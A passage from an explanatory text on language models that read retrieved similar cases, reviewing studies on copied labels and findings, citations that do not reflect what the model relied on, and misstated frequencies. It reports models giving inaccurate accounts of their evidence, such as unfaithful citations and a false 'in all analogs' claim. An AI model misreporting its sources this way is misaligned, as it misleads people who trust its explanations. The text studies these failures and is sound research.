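In some newer systems, a language model reads the similar cases before any person does. A search program finds past records that resemble the present one and copies them into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then writes a prediction and often describes the cases.

The retrieved cases become part of the language model's input. Replacing Claire with another driver has no effect on a logistic regression's prediction, but if her record is in a language model's prompt, replacing it can change the answer. The cases are therefore more plausibly among the model's reasons, but a mistake in Claire's record can now cause a wrong prediction as well as a misleading explanation. The model also draws on Sarah's record and on its training, so including a case in the prompt doesn't prove that the model used it.

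### Predicting deaths after a hospital stay

In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on cancer patients discharged from a Boston hospital. The system predicts whether a patient will die within 90 days, using the discharge summary that doctors write at the end of a stay.

The program turns the summary into a representation and finds the five past patients with the highest cosine similarity. It puts their summaries in the prompt, most similar first, and states after each one whether the patient survived. The present patient's summary and the question come last. The model, a small one called Qwen3-8B, answers POSITIVE for survival or NEGATIVE for death, and the program converts the probabilities of those two words into a risk score:

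score = P(NEGATIVE) / ( P(NEGATIVE) + P(POSITIVE) )

The model doesn't describe the cases, so the experiment tests only its predictions. The table gives averages over 11 types of cancer. About 16 per cent of the patients died. "Ranking" is the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived, so random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| What the model saw | Ranking | Correct predictions | Predicted to die |
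|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's summary, original wording of the question | 82.8% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Patient's summary, improved wording | 85.8% | 75.1% | 36% |
| The same, plus five random patients | 80.9% | 82.7% | 18% |
| The same, plus five similar patients | 81.8% | 82.8% | 18% |

Rankings made with similar patients as examples were not statistically significantly better than those made with random patients, and both were worse than rankings made from the patient's own summary alone. A better search program recovered about half of the loss, and the loss was smaller with a larger model, but the examples didn't improve the ranking in any version.

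The examples raised the share of correct predictions because the model had been predicting far too many deaths and now predicted fewer. Predicting survival for everyone would have done better, with 83.6 per cent correct. Raising the cut-off for predicting death, without showing any examples, gave 86.5 per cent correct predictions.

The similar patients did contain useful information. The share of the five who died, used as a risk score without any language model, had a ranking of 72 per cent. But the patient's own summary was a better guide, and the model relied on it less when it was also shown the examples. Zhan and colleagues estimated that the model's answer gave a weight of 0.55 to its original reading of the summary and 0.43 to the number of deaths among the examples. If the model had ignored the examples, these weights would have been 1 and 0.

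Even when the patients in the prompt were chosen at random, including more who had died raised the predicted risk. A library balanced for training, where half the patients died, would therefore probably raise the model's predictions as well as give the wrong frequency of death.

Zhan and colleagues followed up a study by Anil and colleagues, in which five similar patients improved a larger model's ranking for glioma, a type of brain tumour, from 74.2 to 81.3 per cent. That study didn't test random patients, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from similarity. Zhan and colleagues suggest that similar cases may help most when the patient's own notes are less informative.

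Precedents seem to have helped more in *GLARE* (2025), a system that predicts criminal charges. Its accuracy fell from 89.7 to 80.0 per cent without the part that supplies reasoning from precedents. That reasoning may be more useful to a model than the outcome alone, but removing it doesn't show whether similar precedents work better than random ones.

Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues (2024) provide weaker evidence in *CBR-RAG*. They gave a model three retrieved cases for each of 32 questions about Australian law, and its answers became 1.94 per cent more similar to the reference answers. But the same model had written the reference answers from pairs of cases in the library, so retrieving those cases would bring its wording closer to the reference whether or not the answer was legally sound.

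### Copying from the most similar case

In *Z-ICL* (2022), Lyu, Min and colleagues described a "copying effect", in which a model repeats the label of an example that closely resembles the present case. They asked two models whether customer reviews were positive or negative, and included a copy of each review among the examples. When the copy had the wrong label, one model repeated that label 74 per cent of the time and the other 82 per cent. With randomly chosen examples, wrong labels had made little difference.

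Those models are old, but current ones also follow wrong labels. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested commercial models that choose from a list of options, such as which team should handle a customer's message. Similar labelled examples raised the accuracy of one model, Jev, by 7.7 points. When 30 per cent of the library had plausible but wrong labels, Jev lost 7.0 points. Six other models lost an average of 12.6 points, and four of them did worse than with no examples.

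A wrong label removes good evidence and adds bad evidence. To separate the two effects, Bodner started with prompts containing three correctly labelled examples and either deleted some examples or changed their labels. The loss was 13.1 points greater when labels were changed than when examples were deleted, so it is better to leave out a doubtful record than to show it. The loss grew by another 13.2 points when all the wrong labels named the same option instead of different ones. A clinic that keeps entering the same wrong diagnosis would produce this kind of error.

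Models can also copy the text of a case. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had an older general-purpose model write reports on 100 chest X-rays, with the reports of the three most similar past X-rays in the prompt. Adding the retrieved reports raised a score that penalises both missed and invented findings, from 0.20 to 0.40. But 76 per cent of the new reports contained a finding that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's report on the patient. Chance overlap would explain about 18 per cent.

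Nearly all the new reports (95 per cent) repeated at least eight consecutive words from another patient's report that weren't in the radiologist's report. Some of these passages described the other patient's medical devices or past surgery, such as "right breast is absent". Setting a minimum similarity wouldn't have helped much, because the error was about as common with the most similar X-rays (84 per cent) as with the least similar (80 per cent). For 24 of the 28 patients with no recorded disease, the search returned at least one report of disease. The library held only 400 X-rays, and a larger one might have provided better matches.

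*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that even models that reason step by step can copy steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from a worked example whose wording resembles the question.

### Citing a case that doesn't support the statement

When a model describes the cases, it can cite a real case for something that isn't in it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives an example from a court filing, which attributed a quotation to a real decision that doesn't contain it. This error is harder to catch than an invented case, because a reader who looks up the name will find a real decision.

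A language model may cite a case that supports its statement without having used that case to produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore defines a faithful citation as one where the source supports the statement and the model relied on that source to produce the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation can be moved to the wrong source. A model answered questions from five numbered passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copied four words from one of those sentences, added them to a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary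 of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

The citation moved in 9 to 15 per cent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 3 per cent on a set about other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan call these citations unfaithful. Three versions of the model trained further to answer correctly did no better. Matching words can therefore determine a citation, but the test doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are wrong, because few ordinary passages contain planted words. Similar patients' records share a lot of wording, so the same thing could easily happen with them, but there seems to be no experiment on this.

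### Testing whether the prediction depends on the cases

Unlike a reader of the finished account, a developer can change the cases and run the model again. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measures a document's effect on a claim by removing it:

effect = Pr(claim | document present) − Pr(claim | document removed)

Replacing or relabelling the cases answers different questions. Suppose the insurer uses a language model and gets these invented results for Sarah.

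| Past drivers in the prompt | Predicted risk of an accident |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Her five nearest, two of whom had accidents | 42% |
| The same five, with an accident recorded for each | 75% |
| Five random drivers, two of whom had accidents | 41% |

Removing the drivers lowers the prediction by seven points, so they had some effect. Relabelling them shows that the prediction depends heavily on their outcomes. But replacing them with random drivers who had the same number of accidents barely changes the prediction, so their resemblance to Sarah hardly mattered. Explaining her 42 per cent risk by what happened to similar drivers would therefore be misleading, even though the model used all five records.

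Zhan and colleagues found much the same with real patients. In a preliminary test, replacing the similar patients with random ones who had the same number of deaths gave a better ranking for all 11 cancers. Shuffling the outcomes among the five similar patients made no detectable difference. In 48 per cent of cases, though, all five had the same outcome, so shuffling changed nothing, which weakens that result.

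The test needs a baseline because any change to the prompt may change a model's answer. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked models whether the facts of a case violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Asking about a different article changed 31 to 59 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, but rewording the same question changed 14 to 23 per cent.

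In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and models changed their answers at most 22 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the models ignored the precedent, because the text around the name stayed the same, and a lawyer reading it might also have kept the same answer. To find out whether a model relies on a retrieved case, the developer has to replace the whole record. Removing all the cases together is also useful, because a model may be able to get the same information from a similar record.

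### "In most similar cases"

A language model can also misstate how often something happened. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that ranks seven investment strategies using similar past months. One of them, HML, buys cheap stocks and sells expensive ones. For a forecast at the end of July 2024, the system retrieved four months, and the model wrote "In all analogs, HML consistently wins".

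The published scores make this doubtful. HML turned out to be the second-best strategy. A simple nearest-neighbour forecast, which seems to average the returns from the retrieved months, produced a ranking whose correlation with the actual one was −0.857, so it can't have placed HML higher than fourth. If the forecast used the same four months, HML can't have been the best strategy in all of them, though it may have made money in each.

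No published experiment seems to have measured how often language models misstate frequencies among retrieved cases. The nearest evidence comes from a microscopy study, *OpenQlaw* (Pandey, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which gave a model lists of flakes of material found in 228 images and asked how many flakes there were. Its count was exactly right 40 per cent of the time when the list was ordinary text and 42 per cent when it was a structured record. When the model could call a counting function, it was right in all 684 trials. In a separate test, the model reported 100 flakes from a list of 97, and 43 per cent of its counts were multiples of five.

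One model's counting accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 15 items, so a model is more likely to count five neighbours correctly than 50. But it can count only the cases it receives. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) points out that a count based on the top k results can fall far below the true total. If 160 past drivers meet the insurer's similarity threshold and the prompt has room for ten, the model has no information about what happened to the other 150.

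Ordinary code can count the outcomes of all 160 cases, because each outcome is already a field in the record. It can also remove duplicates, calculate the confidence interval and give the same answer every time. *ScalableRAG* (2026) similarly uses a function to return exact counts and instructs the model to use them.

Even with a counting function, the model can count the wrong list. In one version of the system that Pandey and colleagues tested, the model called the function in all 60 trials but chose the wrong list in 12 of them. It is safer for the program to choose the records and insert a finished sentence, such as "2 of the 5 nearest drivers had an accident". The model can describe the drivers, but it shouldn't replace the count with "most had no accident", which would also be true if only 1 driver in 50 had one.
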